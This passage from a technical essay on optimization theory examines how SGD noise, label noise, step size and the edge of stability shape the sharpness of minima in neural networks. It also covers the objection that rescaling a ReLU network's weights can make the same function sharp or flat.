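With η = 0.1 and c/B = 0.01, the excess loss is 0.00026 at h = 1 and 0.005 at h = 10, which is 19 times as much. If the noise variance were 0.01 at both minima, the excess loss would still be 0.00026 at h = 1 but only 0.0005 at h = 10, about twice as much. Most of the penalty on sharpness therefore comes from noise growing with curvature. As h approaches 2/η, here 20, the excess loss grows without limit.

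The formula gives the penalty for staying at a sharp minimum, but not how the weights could reach a flatter one. They might jump over a barrier into another basin or drift along the floor of the valley they are already in.

### Jumping out of a sharp basin

Physicists have long calculated how long a randomly jittering particle takes to leave a valley. Xie and colleagues applied this theory to SGD, with the Hessian divided by B as the noise covariance. They found that the average time to escape over a barrier of height ΔL is

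τ = (2π/h_b) × exp[(2BΔL/η) × (s/h_a + (1 − s)/h_b)]

Here h_a is the curvature at the minimum along the escape path, h_b is the size of the downward curvature at the top of the barrier, and s is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the path. Dividing τ by η gives the number of steps.

Suppose that η = 0.1, B = 100, ΔL = 0.005, h_b = 1 and s = ½. Escape then takes about 1.4 million steps from a minimum with h_a = 1, but only about 15,000 from one with h_a = 10. If we double the batch size to 200, escape from the sharper minimum takes 3.8 million steps, so a run of ordinary length would probably never leave it. This would explain why Keskar and colleagues found sharp minima with large batches.

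The derivation assumes that the loss is quadratic near the minimum and near the top of the barrier, that the noise is small, and that the weights settle in the basin long before they leave it. Xie and colleagues tested the formula on a standard function with many minima and on small networks with layers of ten units, trained on four datasets. They simulated each escape 100 times. The logarithm of the escape time grew in proportion to the batch size and to 1/η, as the formula predicts.

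Their test of the effect of curvature is weaker than it looks, because it repeats the test of the learning rate instead of comparing two minima of the same network. To make a minimum sharper, they replaced the loss L(θ), where θ stands for all the weights, with L(√k θ), which multiplies every curvature by k. A step of SGD on the new loss with learning rate η is equivalent to a step on the old loss with learning rate kη.

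Theorists also dispute that the escape time is exponential. Huang and Deng describe a calculation for squared error, where the noise grows with the loss. In that calculation, the escape time depends on the logarithm of the loss and follows a power of the learning rate, and the preference for flat minima remains but is less extreme.

It is also unclear how often there are barriers to cross. Huang and Deng note that separately trained networks are often connected by curved paths along which the loss stays close to zero. In Xie and colleagues' theory, the weights barely move along such a path, because a direction without curvature has no noise. Drift could still move them along it.

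### Drifting along the valley floor

Consider a loss with two weights:

L(a, b) = ½(1 + b²)a²

Every point with a = 0 has zero loss, so the valley floor is the whole b axis. The curvature across the valley is 1 + b², which is smallest at b = 0. Without noise, the weights would stop at the first point they reached on the floor. Noise with no preferred direction keeps moving a to one side or the other. The slope along b is ba², and since a² is positive on both sides, every step moves b slightly toward zero.

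With η = 0.1 and c/B = 0.01 again, b takes about 17,000 steps to move from 3, where the curvature is 10, to 1, where it is 2. At half the learning rate, it takes about 78,000 steps. The number of steps grows roughly as 1/η² because the size of the steps and the variance of a are both proportional to η.

In *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process*, Blanc, Gupta and colleagues (2019) proved a general version of this effect for networks trained on squared error with fresh random noise added to the labels at every step. A solution that fits the original labels perfectly is then stable only if no nearby solution that also fits them perfectly has a smaller Hessian trace.

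The noisy labels are essential to this drift because when a network fits every example exactly, every example's gradient is zero and ordinary SGD stops. Adding label noise is equivalent to running ordinary SGD on a dataset that contains every input twice with conflicting labels, which no network can fit exactly. Blanc and colleagues therefore suggested that ordinary SGD might drift in the same way on data that remain hard to fit.

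They illustrated the effect with a model that had to reconstruct a 100 × 100 matrix from 2,500 measurements. The matrix had rank 5, so it could be described with far fewer numbers than its 10,000 entries. Ordinary SGD fitted the measurements but kept a large test error, whereas with label noise the test error eventually fell to zero. In another experiment, two-layer ReLU networks learned a curve through 12 points. Without label noise, the curves depended on the starting weights and had unnecessary bends, but with it, the networks joined neighboring points by nearly straight lines. So label noise helped SGD find the low-rank structure in the first task, but in the second it produced smooth interpolation between stored examples, which is hard to call an algorithm.

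Blanc and colleagues' analysis covers only about η^(−1.6) steps, in which the weights move a distance of about η^0.4. Damian, Ma and Lee (2021), in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, extended it to long runs and large learning rates. They proved that SGD with label noise, started near a perfect fit, comes close to a stationary point of

loss + (ησ²/B) × R, where R = −(1/2η) Σ ln(1 − ηλᵢ/2)

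Here σ² is the variance of the label noise and the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the Hessian. At small learning rates, R is a quarter of the Hessian's trace. At larger learning rates, it penalizes the biggest eigenvalues more than proportionally. With η = 0.1, an eigenvalue of 1 adds 0.26 to R and an eigenvalue of 10 adds 3.5.

"Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers" tests whether label noise moves SGD toward flatter solutions that generalize better. The experiments train ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, starting from two solutions with 100 percent training accuracy. The first came from full-batch gradient descent and scored 76 percent on test images. The second came from training the network on random labels and then on the true ones, and it scored 48 percent. Training then continued from both with SGD, flipping each label with probability 0.2. The first network reached the accuracy of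 ordinary SGD from random weights, and the second came within 1 percent of it. Test accuracy rose as the trace of the Hessian, a measure of sharpness, fell. The gain may not come from the drift toward flatter regions alone, because randomly flipping labels also changes the average loss that the network minimizes.

*What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?* (Li, Wang and Arora, 2021) described the drift exactly in the limit of small learning rates, for any kind of noise. At learning rate η, the drift takes on the order of 1/η² steps, while jumping between basins generally takes at least on the order of e^(1/η). For η = 0.01, these are 10,000 and about 10⁴³ steps. Both expressions leave out constants that could change these numbers a great deal, but at small learning rates only the drift is fast enough to matter.

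Their theorem requires a smooth loss, which excludes ReLU networks. It also requires the number of nonzero eigenvalues to be the same at every solution along the valley. This excludes points where additional eigenvalues are zero, which are often the simplest solutions by the measure used in singular learning theory.

The kind of noise determines which measure of flatness improves. With label noise, the drift described by Li and colleagues lowers the trace of the Hessian. With noise of equal strength in every direction, the drift lowers the sum of the logarithms of the Hessian's nonzero eigenvalues. Half of that sum is the part of the description length that depends on curvature. The two measures can conflict. In the earlier comparison, network A had a larger trace than network B but a shorter description. If both lay on one valley floor, label noise would favor B and uniform noise would favor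 A. Noise that follows the Hessian, as SGD's roughly does, can therefore lead to a solution with a lower trace but a longer description.

In some models, a lower trace gives a shorter description. Li and colleagues studied a linear model with d inputs, of which only κ matter, and wrote each coefficient as u² − v². Lowering the trace then roughly amounts to lowering the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, which sets most of them to zero. SGD with label noise finds the right coefficients from on the order of κ ln d examples, while gradient descent from large starting weights needs on the order of d. For 10 relevant inputs out of 10,000, κ ln d is about 92. The result depends on writing the coefficients in this form, since all perfect fits of an ordinary linear model have the same curvature.

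Ordinary batch noise is harder to analyze because its covariance need not stay proportional to the Hessian. Damian and colleagues constructed an example in which SGD with batch noise cycles forever, so no single measure of flatness always decreases during training.

### The penalty from finite steps

The size of the steps introduces a bias even without noise. With η = 0.1 and curvature 1, a step of gradient descent multiplies the weight by 0.9. Sliding smoothly downhill for the same time would multiply it by e^(−0.1), or 0.905. We can account for the difference by finding a slightly different loss on which a smooth slide matches the discrete steps. For full-batch gradient descent, this is approximately

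loss + (η/4) × |gradient|²

In the example, sliding on the modified loss multiplies the weight by 0.9003.

Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021), in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, derived the corresponding loss for SGD that uses every example once per epoch. Averaged over all possible orders of the batches, the weights after one epoch lie close to a smooth path on

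loss + (η/4) × the average of |batch gradient|² over the batches

The extra term combines the squared size of the full gradient, which is zero at every minimum, with the average squared error of the batch gradients, which can be nonzero there. If the noise covariance is c/B times the Hessian, the second part equals (ηc/4B) times the Hessian's trace. When c is the variance of the label noise, this equals Damian and colleagues' penalty at small learning rates, so the drift and the finite-step penalty are two descriptions of the same effect.

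Smith and colleagues also showed that the bias doesn't require randomness. If SGD goes through the batches in any fixed order and then in reverse, it follows the modified loss to the same accuracy without averaging over orders. The bias comes from the differences between batches, which remain even when the order is fixed.

The derivation requires the learning rate times the number of batches per epoch to be small, but with 500 batches and a learning rate of 0.1, the product is 50. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that this is an extreme approximation and that higher-order terms may matter in practice. Their experiments still provide evidence that the penalty matters. When they added it to the loss explicitly and trained with a small learning rate, test accuracy matched that of training with a larger learning rate.

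If an explicit penalty can replace the effect of large steps, noise may not be necessary for good generalization. The full-batch results of Lotfi and colleagues and Pakman and colleagues also suggest this, but both studies restricted the weights severely, so they are weak evidence about ordinary networks. Damian and colleagues' results suggest that noise helps when nothing else regularizes the network. They trained without weight decay or altered images, and the network from full-batch training improved when they added label noise.

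### When the noise leads to sharper minima

The link between noise and flatness depends on the noise covariance being roughly proportional to the Hessian. This is plausible for a network with one output, the case that Blanc et al. and Damian et al. analyzed. It can fail when a network has several outputs and some labels are noisier than others. *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (Xu, Beneventano et al., 2026) solves a model in which the bias toward flatness then reverses.

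Xu and colleagues study a deep linear network trained on labels that follow a linear rule plus noise. Scaling one layer's weights up and the next layer's down by the same factor leaves the function unchanged, so the best solutions include arbitrarily sharp ones, as measured by the trace. They used Smith and colleagues' modified loss to calculate which of the best solutions has the smallest gradient noise, but did not solve for the path of SGD.

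We can work out the smallest case by hand. Suppose that two inputs with variance 1 should each be copied to an output. Input k reaches its output through one hidden unit with incoming weight aₖ and outgoing weight bₖ, where aₖbₖ = 1. The trace is then

2(a₁² + a₂²) + 2(b₁² + b₂²)

The minimum is 8, when all four weights are 1. Now let the label noise have variance 1 for output 1 and variance 100 for output 2. The average squared size of the gradient of a single example is

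101(a₁² + a₂²) + 2(b₁² + 100b₂²)

Each hidden unit also has a connection to the other output. Its weight is zero, but its gradient still picks up the noise in the other label, so both incoming weights have the factor 101, the sum of the two variances. The outgoing weight b₁ only has the factor 2, because output 1 has little label noise. The gradient noise is smallest with a₁ at about 0.38 and b₁ at about 2.67. Compared with setting all weights to 1, the noise falls from 404 to 313, but the trace rises from 8 to 18.7, because the trace weights both outputs equally while the gradient noise depends mostly on the output with noisy labels.

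In the general model, SGD selects the flattest solution only if the label noise is equally strong for all outputs and uncorrelated between them. As the noise becomes more unequal, the solution becomes sharper, without limit. In a deep version of the two-output example, if the standard deviations of the noise differ by a large factor, the trace is about that many times its minimum.

Xu and colleagues tested these predictions with ordinary multilayer networks, recurrent networks and transformers, on both regression and classification. In every case, more unequal label noise led to sharper solutions. The effect leveled off when the noise was very unequal, which they attribute to training runs too short to reach the sharpest solutions. In a linear network, the trace stopped rising when they switched from SGD to full-batch gradient descent, so this kind of sharpening comes from the noise.

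The final trace in the model does not depend on the starting weights, so sharpness rises during training if the network starts flatter than its final solution and falls if it starts sharper. The change in sharpness is therefore weak evidence of what SGD favors. Comparing the final solution with the flattest one that fits the data equally well is a better test.

Many real tasks probably have unequal label noise. Xu and colleagues give the example of text, where common words such as "the" are often easy to predict and nouns and verbs are much harder. They suggest that this unequal noise could explain why transformers become sharper in training, but their theory covers only small learning rates, and they note that large ones might suppress the effect.

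The sharper solution doesn't necessarily have higher test error. In the linear model, if the training inputs vary in every direction, all the best solutions compute the same function and so have the same test error, however much their sharpness differs.

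## How the learning rate limits sharpness

The noise penalty on sharp minima grows without limit as the curvature approaches 2/η, where η is the learning rate. Above that value, gradient descent cannot settle even without noise, as in the two-weight bowl. At η = 0.1, the limit is 20. With a curvature of 15, each step multiplies the weight's displacement from the bottom by −0.5, so after ten steps the weight is about a thousandth as far away. With a curvature of 25, each step multiplies the displacement by −1.5, so after ten steps the weight is about 58 times as far away.

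In a network with many weights, gradient descent moves away from a minimum if even one eigenvalue of the Hessian there exceeds 2/η, where η is the learning rate. It therefore can't settle in minima sharper than 2/η, and a larger learning rate rules out more of them. Lei Wu and co-authors suggested in 2018 that this instability might act as an implicit regularizer.

### Sharpness rises to the limit

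The limit matters because sharpness can rise a great deal during training. In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) trained a small fully connected network on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with full-batch gradient descent. With a learning rate so small that the limit was 600, the sharpness rose almost continually until the network had fitted 99 percent of the images. They called this progressive sharpening. On a larger convolutional network, with steps small enough to approximate continuous descent, the sharpness rose from 6.3 to a peak of 2,227.6.

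At η = 0.01, the small network's sharpness rose to the limit of 200, and the weights began to swing back and forth along the steepest direction. The swings grew for about 215 steps with little effect, and then the loss spiked. After that, the network trained at the edge of stability, where the sharpness stayed at or slightly above 200 and the loss kept falling over the long run despite many short rises. When the researchers cut the learning rate from 2/200 to 2/300 partway through a run, the sharpness immediately started rising again and stopped at the new limit of 300.

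If each step carries over a fraction β of the previous one, the usual form of momentum raises the limit to (2 + 2β)/η, and sharpness levels off there. For β = 0.9, the limit is 3.8/η. The other exception is cross-entropy loss, where sharpness usually drops at the end of training. For a classifier with two labels, the curvature of the loss with respect to the output score is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the correct label. This curvature falls from 0.25 at p = 0.5 to about 0.01 at p = 0.99, so a network moves to a flatter region when it becomes more confident in the same answers.

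Nobody has a general explanation for progressive sharpening. *Understanding Sharpness Dynamics in NN Training with a Minimalist Example* (2025) reports that it is stronger with more data, more layers and larger batches. *A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data* (2026) proves that it happens in one tiny classifier, in which some examples move toward the decision boundary, where p(1 − p) is largest.

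Litman (2026), in *The Origin of Edge of Stability*, explains part of the puzzle by adding up the changes in loss. If d is the length of a step and r the average curvature along it, weighted toward its start, the step changes the loss by exactly

−½d² × (2/η − r)

Summed over training, d² × (2/η − r) equals twice the total fall in loss, which is finite. So if the sum of squared step lengths grows without limit, the average curvature along the steps, weighted by d², must approach 2/η. If the sum is finite, the average can stay below 2/η. For example, on a bowl with curvature 1, gradient descent at η = 0.1 settles down, and the average curvature is 1, while 2/η is 20. The argument shows that a run must reach the edge if it keeps moving, but it doesn't explain why networks keep moving.

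### Why training survives the edge

On an exact bowl, a sharpness above 2/η is fatal. Networks survive because their curvature changes from place to place, as it does in the valley from the discussion of noise-driven drift:

L(a, b) = ½(1 + b²)a²

Suppose η = 0.1 and the weights start at b = 5 and a = 0.01. The curvature across the valley is 26, above the limit of 20, so each step flips the sign of a and multiplies its size by 1.6. The slope along b is ba², which at first is too small to matter. After 11 steps, |a| has reached 1.2, the loss has risen from 0.0013 to 13, and the swings have reduced b to 4.2, where the curvature is 19. The swings now shrink, but they keep reducing b until a is close to zero. By then b is 3.2 and the curvature is 11, so the weights have reached a flatter part of the valley without any gradient noise.

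Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, showed that the same thing happens with losses in general. Let S be the sharpness, u the direction of the steepest curvature, and x the displacement of the weights along u. The gradient at the displaced point is approximately

gradient at the center + xS u + ½x² ∇S

where ∇S is the direction in which the sharpness rises fastest, with a length equal to the rate of the rise. The middle term produces the swings. The last term comes from the third derivatives of the loss, which a quadratic approximation leaves out. Because it contains x², it has the same sign on both sides of the valley, so every step against the gradient also lowers the sharpness. In the two-weight valley, this term is the slope ba².

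Let y be the amount by which the sharpness exceeds 2/η. Then x and y change together:

new x = −(1 + ηy) x

new y = y + η(α − ½βx²)

Here α is the rate at which ordinary descent on the loss raises the sharpness, and β is the squared length of ∇S. While x is small, the sharpness rises by ηα per step. Once y is positive, the swings grow. When x exceeds √(2α/β), the sharpness starts to fall. After it drops below 2/η, the swings shrink and the sharpness begins to rise again. Predator-prey equations in ecology have the same form. In the two-weight valley, α is nearly zero, so the sharpness goes through the cycle once and ends well below 2/η.

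Damian, Nichani and Lee proved that, under certain conditions, gradient descent stays close to the path of a procedure that lowers the loss while keeping the sharpness at or below 2/η. Their proof covers only the case where a single eigenvalue is near the limit. In real networks, several often reach it, and the oscillations then interact chaotically.

It is easier to follow the average path. In *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (2024), Cohen, Damian and colleagues averaged the gradient over the swings. The average of x is zero, so the middle term disappears, but the average of x² is not. The averaged weights therefore slide along

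gradient of the loss + ½σ² ∇S

where σ² is the average of x². Only one value of σ², 2α/β, exactly cancels progressive sharpening and holds the sharpness at 2/η. Sliding with this value is the same as removing from the gradient the part that would raise the sharpness. The method extends to any number of eigenvalues at the limit.

The derivation of the central flow is informal, but the flow closely matched real full-batch training over long runs on several architectures and predicted the size of the oscillations. Adding a penalty on squared gradients to account for finite steps was only slightly more accurate than gradient flow before the edge of stability, and it failed at the edge. The central flow never lets the sharpness exceed 2/η, but *Edge Flow* (2026) reports that the real sharpness settles somewhat above this value once several eigenvalues reach the edge. The flow proposed in that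 paper lets the size of the oscillations lag behind the sharpness, so it reproduces the overshoot when training first reaches the edge.

### A stricter limit for SGD

Training on mini-batches makes the limit stricter, because each step has to be stable on the loss of its own batch. Suppose a network fits 100 examples by lookup, with one weight wᵢ for each example, an output of s × wᵢ, and a loss of half the squared error. The curvature of a single example's loss along its own weight is s², but the curvature of the average loss over all 100 examples is s²/100. At η = 0.1, full-batch gradient descent is stable as long as s²/100 is below 2/η = 20, so s² can be as large as 2,000. SGD with a batch of one multiplies the error in wᵢ by 1 − 0.1s² whenever it draws example i, so s² has to stay below 20 for the error to shrink.

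Every eigenvalue of the full Hessian is s²/100 here, and the trace, their sum, is s². The limit 2/η thus applies to the largest eigenvalue for gradient descent and to the trace for SGD. *The Implicit Regularization of Dynamical Stability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Wu and Su, 2023) proved the trace limit for any minimum with zero loss that is stable under SGD with a batch size of one. This limit does not depend on the number of weights, whereas an earlier bound on the trace grew with it. *The alignment property of SGD noise* (Wu, Wang and Su, 2022) had already given a bound without this dependence for the square root of the sum of the squared eigenvalues.

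Which of the two limits applies can determine what a model learns. In the linear model with coefficients written as u² − v², a low trace favors solutions that use few inputs, as it did with label noise. The largest eigenvalue depends roughly on only the largest coefficient, so gradient descent's limit does little to prevent overfitting, because the model can still give every input a moderate coefficient. In experiments with 20 examples and 30 inputs, of which 3 mattered, *(S)GD over Diagonal Linear Networks* (2023) found that larger steps lowered the largest eigenvalue at the end of full-batch training and the trace at the end of SGD training.

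These results hold only at minima that fit every example exactly, and most training takes place elsewhere. *Edge of Stochastic Stability* (Andreyev and Beneventano, 2024) introduces Batch Sharpness, the curvature of a batch's own loss along that batch's gradient, averaged over batches with more weight on those with large gradients. In image classifiers, Batch Sharpness rose to 2/η and stayed near it through the later part of training for every batch size tested. The sharpness of the full loss leveled off lower, and lowest for the smallest batches. In the lookup example with a batch of one, Batch Sharpness is s² and the full sharpness is s²/100.

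SGD always oscillates because its gradients are noisy, so oscillation alone doesn't show that curvature is limiting the run. Andreyev and Beneventano tested for a curvature limit by suddenly raising the learning rate or shrinking the batch. If only gradient noise causes the oscillation, it grows somewhat and then settles. If curvature is limiting the run, the loss spikes and the weights jump to another region. The spikes appeared only after Batch Sharpness had reached 2/η. *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2026) used the same kind of test to show that SGD with momentum also trains at a curvature limit, whose level depends on the batch size.

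Why the full sharpness settles lower was an open question until Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026), in *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, added gradient noise to the equations for x and y. Progressive sharpening stops when the average of x² reaches 2α/β, whatever causes the swings. In full-batch training, only instability can make the swings that large. In SGD, noise supplies part of x² at every step, so the swings would keep growing unless the sharpness sat below 2/η, where each step damps them a little. Balancing the two effects gives

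gap below 2/η = ηβσᵤ² / 4α

where σᵤ² is now the variance of the gradient noise along the steepest direction. It is inversely proportional to the batch size, so the gap should be as well.

Liao and colleagues trained networks on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with a sharpness limit of 200. The sharpness of a fully connected network settled at 207.8 with full batches, 207.4 with batches of 1,000 and 190.8 with batches of 50. A convolutional network settled at 202 with full batches and 131 with batches of 50. In the fully connected network, the gap between mini-batch and full-batch sharpness shrank slightly faster than the theory predicts, as the batch size to the power −1.27 instead of −1. The size of the gap is harder to predict because the prediction is sensitive to how one measures α, so the experiments mainly support the trend.

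Noise in the weights also lowers the limit on sharpness. Marusic, Wenger and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Edge of Stability in Variational Training Without Priors*, studied networks that learn a mean and a spread for each weight, as Hinton and van Camp's did, but without the penalty for description length. If training estimates the gradient from M random draws of the weights, and the noise in the gradient from one draw is as strong as the signal, the limit is roughly (2/η)/(1 + 1/M). With a single draw, this is half the usual limit of 2/η. Fewer draws led to flatter minima and better results on shifted test data.

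### What the limit leaves free

The link between learning rate and sharpness is among the best-established results in this field, but it gives limited support to the claim that training favors flat minima. Full-batch training moves toward sharper regions until it reaches a limit set by the learning rate, so the final sharpness depends heavily on a setting the researcher chose. Halving the learning rate doubles this limit, and many training schedules lower the learning rate toward the end.

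The limit also constrains description length very little, because the largest eigenvalue adds little to it. In Liao and colleagues' convolutional network, the drop in that eigenvalue from 202 to 131 would by itself save 0.3 bits. A limit on the trace constrains description length more, but Wu and Su's theorem covers only batches of one at minima with zero loss. Staying at the edge of stability may also change the other eigenvalues by sending training along a different path, but the theory doesn't imply that this must shorten the description.

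In the simplest networks, the limit on sharpness doesn't change the learned function. *Product-Stability* (Gan, 2026) analyzes a network with two weights whose output depends only on their product. For a class of losses that includes two-label cross-entropy, the paper proves that gradient descent started near a minimum with sharpness slightly above 2/η moves away, oscillates between two branches, and drifts to a minimum with sharpness just below 2/η. The product of the weights is the same at both minima, so the network computes the same function at either one.

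### Stable minima that memorize

In larger networks, minima with sharpness below the limit can compute different functions, and the limit restricts which ones. *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks* (2021) argues that at minima stable under SGD, the network's output changes only gradually with the input. Wu and Su proved that stable minima of two-layer ReLU networks generalize, for both SGD and full-batch gradient descent, assuming noiseless labels that the network fits exactly.

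With noisy labels and many input dimensions, the guarantee becomes very weak. *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality* (Liang, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) shows this for two-layer ReLU networks whose inputs are spread evenly over a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions. The gap between training and test error at stable minima vanishes as the data grow, but in the worst case it shrinks no faster than n^(−2/(d+1)) for n examples. At that rate, halving the gap in 20 dimensions takes about 1,400 times as much data. With weight decay, the gap shrinks at least as fast as about n^(−1/4) in any number of dimensions, so 16 times as much data is enough to halve it.

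The reason lies in how ReLU units affect curvature. A ReLU unit outputs zero until its weighted input passes a threshold, so it is active only for inputs on one side of a boundary. Examples that leave it inactive do not contribute to the curvature along its weights. Liang and colleagues proved that low sharpness limits the sum, over all units, of the unit's strength times a factor of roughly

(1 − t)^(d+2)

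where t is the distance from the center of the ball to the unit's boundary. For a unit with its boundary at t = 0.8 in 10 dimensions, the factor is about 4 billionths. Such a unit can have enormous weights and barely affect the sharpness. Each one is active on only a small cap at the edge of the ball, and the number of separate caps that fit around the ball grows exponentially with the dimension. A network can therefore fit the noise in its training labels cap by cap and still sit at a flat minimum by this measure.

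They observed this in training and called it neural shattering. They trained a network with 2,048 hidden units to learn a linear rule in 10 dimensions from 512 examples, with noise of variance 1 in the labels. Full-batch gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.9 ended with a sharpness near the limit of 2.2. Each unit was active on at most 10 percent of the examples, but its weights stayed large. The mean squared error against the true rule was about 1.1, roughly the same as if the network had memorized every noisy label. With weight decay and a learning rate of 0.01, all units stayed active and the error was about 0.055.

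The second network had a far higher limit on sharpness, 200, and a much smaller error, so in this case small weights produced the low error that flatness was supposed to produce. The task favors weight decay, because a linear rule needs only small weights. Evenly spread inputs are an extreme case, and real images or text probably leave less room for separate caps. Still, the result shows that a flat minimum doesn't always mean the network has learned a reusable algorithm, since a network that uses lookup can also be flat if each stored example has its own rarely active units.

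The limit also changes which examples a network learns first. In *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution* (2026), Kwag, Ganesh and colleagues trained a network to tell cars from trucks in 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. When the sharpness reached 2/η, they split the run into two copies. One kept the same learning rate and stayed at the edge of stability. The other continued at half the rate, which doubled the limit and let its sharpness rise again. They compared the copies at equal values of learning rate times number of steps.

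The copy at the edge made faster progress on mislabeled images and on images altered to be extreme examples of their class. It made slower progress on typical images and on those near the boundary between the classes. If limiting sharpness favored the general rule over the exceptions, we would expect slower progress on the mislabeled images.

A group benefits only if its gradient lines up with the steepest direction of the loss and does not fade during training. When the researchers moved the extreme images the same distance in random directions, their gradients no longer lined up and the advantage largely disappeared. With cross-entropy, the network soon became confident about the extreme images and their gradients shrank, so only the mislabeled images benefited. In a smaller controlled experiment, the extreme images were associated with rarely active units that had large weights, as in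 neural shattering.

These experiments used full batches and mostly two classes, and the effect weakened as the number of classes grew. The evidence on test performance is more limited, with one run per setting. On the harder task of telling cats from dogs, staying at the edge made the network more robust to deliberately altered test images near the class boundary, but only when training images near that boundary dominated the steepest direction. When the extreme images dominated it, the copy that had left the edge was more robust.

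## The reparameterization objection

*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) shows that, for ReLU networks, one can easily construct two settings of the weights that compute the same function even though one is far flatter than the other. Test error depends only on the function, so it is the same for both settings, and flatness alone cannot explain how well the function generalizes.

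### Rescaling the layers

An active ReLU unit passes on its weighted input unchanged, so doubling that input doubles the output. Multiplying all the weights into a unit by a positive number α and dividing all the weights out of it by α therefore leaves the network's outputs unchanged.

The smallest example has an input of 1, a correct output of 1, and two weights:

L(w₁, w₂) = ½(w₁w₂ − 1)²

Every pair of weights with product 1 fits perfectly. There, the Hessian has w₂² and w₁² on the diagonal and 1 off the diagonal. One eigenvalue is zero because the loss stays constant along the curve of solutions. The other equals the trace, w₁² + w₂², which is 2 at (1, 1), 100.01 at (10, 0.1) and about a million at (1000, 0.001), although all three pairs give the same function.

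Dinh and colleagues proved that at any minimum of a ReLU network with one hidden layer where the Hessian is not zero, the weights can be rescaled to make the Hessian's largest eigenvalue as large as one likes without changing the function the network computes. Looking at more eigenvalues doesn't help much, because in a deeper network one rescaling can enlarge all the nonzero eigenvalues except about as many as the smallest layer has weights.

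Keskar and colleagues' measure has the same problem. Their box extends at least 0.001 to either side of every weight, so once rescaling shrinks a layer's weights below 0.001, the box contains a point where those weights are all zero and the network's output no longer depends on its input. Dinh and colleagues could not find a similar construction for a variant of the measure that searches only a random subspace.

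Volume fails differently, because it is infinite for every minimum. In the example, the weights that keep the output between 0.9 and 1.1 form a strip around the curve w₁w₂ = 1. The strip has an area of 0.46 between w₁ = 1 and w₁ = 10, and the same area over each further tenfold increase in w₁.

Rescaling can make any good solution sharp, but it can't make any solution arbitrarily flat. In the example, no copy has a trace below 2.

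### Changing the coordinates

The rescaled copies are different points in one weight space, but one can also keep the network fixed and write its weights in other units. If v = 10w, the loss ½w² has curvature 1 in w and 0.01 in v. This change of units affects all minima alike, but one can instead stretch the weight axis only near a chosen minimum. Dinh and colleagues drew a loss with several equally curved minima and used such a stretch to make one much flatter or sharper than the others. They concluded that one can infer nothing about generalization from the geometry of the loss without first fixing the parameterization.

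Some common training methods reparameterize the network. Weight normalization, for example, replaces a unit's weight vector w with s × v/|v|, where the number s sets the length of w and v sets only its direction. The length of v doesn't affect the function the network computes, so rescaling v can make any minimum arbitrarily flat or sharp with respect to v.

*On the curvature of the loss landscape* (2023) replies that Dinh and colleagues measured both versions against the same reference space, although each curvature makes sense only relative to its own parameter space. On this view, curvature should change with the coordinates. This is reasonable in geometry, but it leaves open which parameter space should matter for generalization.

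### What happens to the description length

The original argument was about description length in bits, and the sharpest direction contributes only a few of those bits. In the two-weight example, the output changes by w₂ per unit change in w₁, and by w₁ per unit change in w₂. If the output may change by 0.1, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's rules give both weights a half-width of 0.05 at (1, 1). At (10, 0.1), the half-widths are 0.5 for w₁ and 0.005 for w₂. Specifying w₁ then takes 3.3 fewer bits and specifying w₂ takes 3.3 more, so the total is unchanged, although the Hessian trace grows fiftyfold.

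The cancellation is exact only because the unit has one weight on either side. Take a unit with d incoming and k outgoing weights in a network with a single output. Multiplying the incoming weights by α divides the output's sensitivity to each of them by α, and multiplies its sensitivity to each outgoing weight by α. The box cost is the sum of the logarithms of these sensitivities plus a constant, so it changes by

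(k − d) log α

For a unit with 100 incoming weights and one outgoing weight, α = 10 lowers the penalty by 329 bits, and a larger α lowers it further, without limit. Flat minimum search on a ReLU network would therefore favor ever-larger incoming weights. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber used sigmoid units, whose outputs are bounded, so this rescaling would have changed the function their networks computed.

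The box cost can fall without limit because it leaves out the range the weights come from. A weight known to lie in a range of length R takes log₂(R/2Δ) bits at half-width Δ. If the rescaling also stretches the range of each incoming weight by α and shrinks the range of each outgoing weight by α, the range terms add d log α and subtract k log α, which cancels the shift exactly. If Alice and Bob instead fix one range beforehand, α can grow only until the weights leave that range.

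The KL divergence also stays the same when the same transformation is applied to both the prior and the distribution of trained weights. Dinh and colleagues traced the trouble with flatness to the loss of this invariance, which disappears if the prior stays fixed while the weights are transformed. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds* (Rouchouse, Gonon and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with one ReLU unit, a Gaussian prior centered on zero, and noise in each weight as large as the weight itself. With a prior of standard deviation 1, the KL divergence is 1 nat at weights (1, 1) and 99 nats at (10, 0.1), although both settings compute the same function.

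Sending this particular copy takes 99 nats. Alice only needs Bob to end up with the right function, so she can rescale the weights first and send the copy that takes the fewest nats. A sharp minimum therefore doesn't show that its function takes many bits to send, since a flatter copy may exist. Rouchouse and colleagues used this idea to get better PAC-Bayes bounds by searching for the rescalings of the trained weights and the prior that minimize the KL divergence. Normally the prior can't depend on the data, but rescaling it doesn't change its distribution over functions, so the guarantee still holds.

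They also proved that the bound holds with an even smaller KL term. A ReLU network can be described by the signs of its weights and the products of weights along every path from input to output, which don't change under rescaling. The KL divergence between the two distributions of these descriptions is never larger than the one between the distributions of weights. Nobody has a general formula for this smaller divergence, even for Gaussians, but the best rescaling of the weights can be computed. It typically made the KL term four times smaller and the bound about twice as tight, which made some vacuous bounds for small networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 non-vacuous.

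The objection refutes the claim that low sharpness is necessary for a short description. The coding argument still holds if the code includes a prior and Alice can choose among equivalent copies, but it then depends more on the prior than on flatness.

### Measures that survive rescaling

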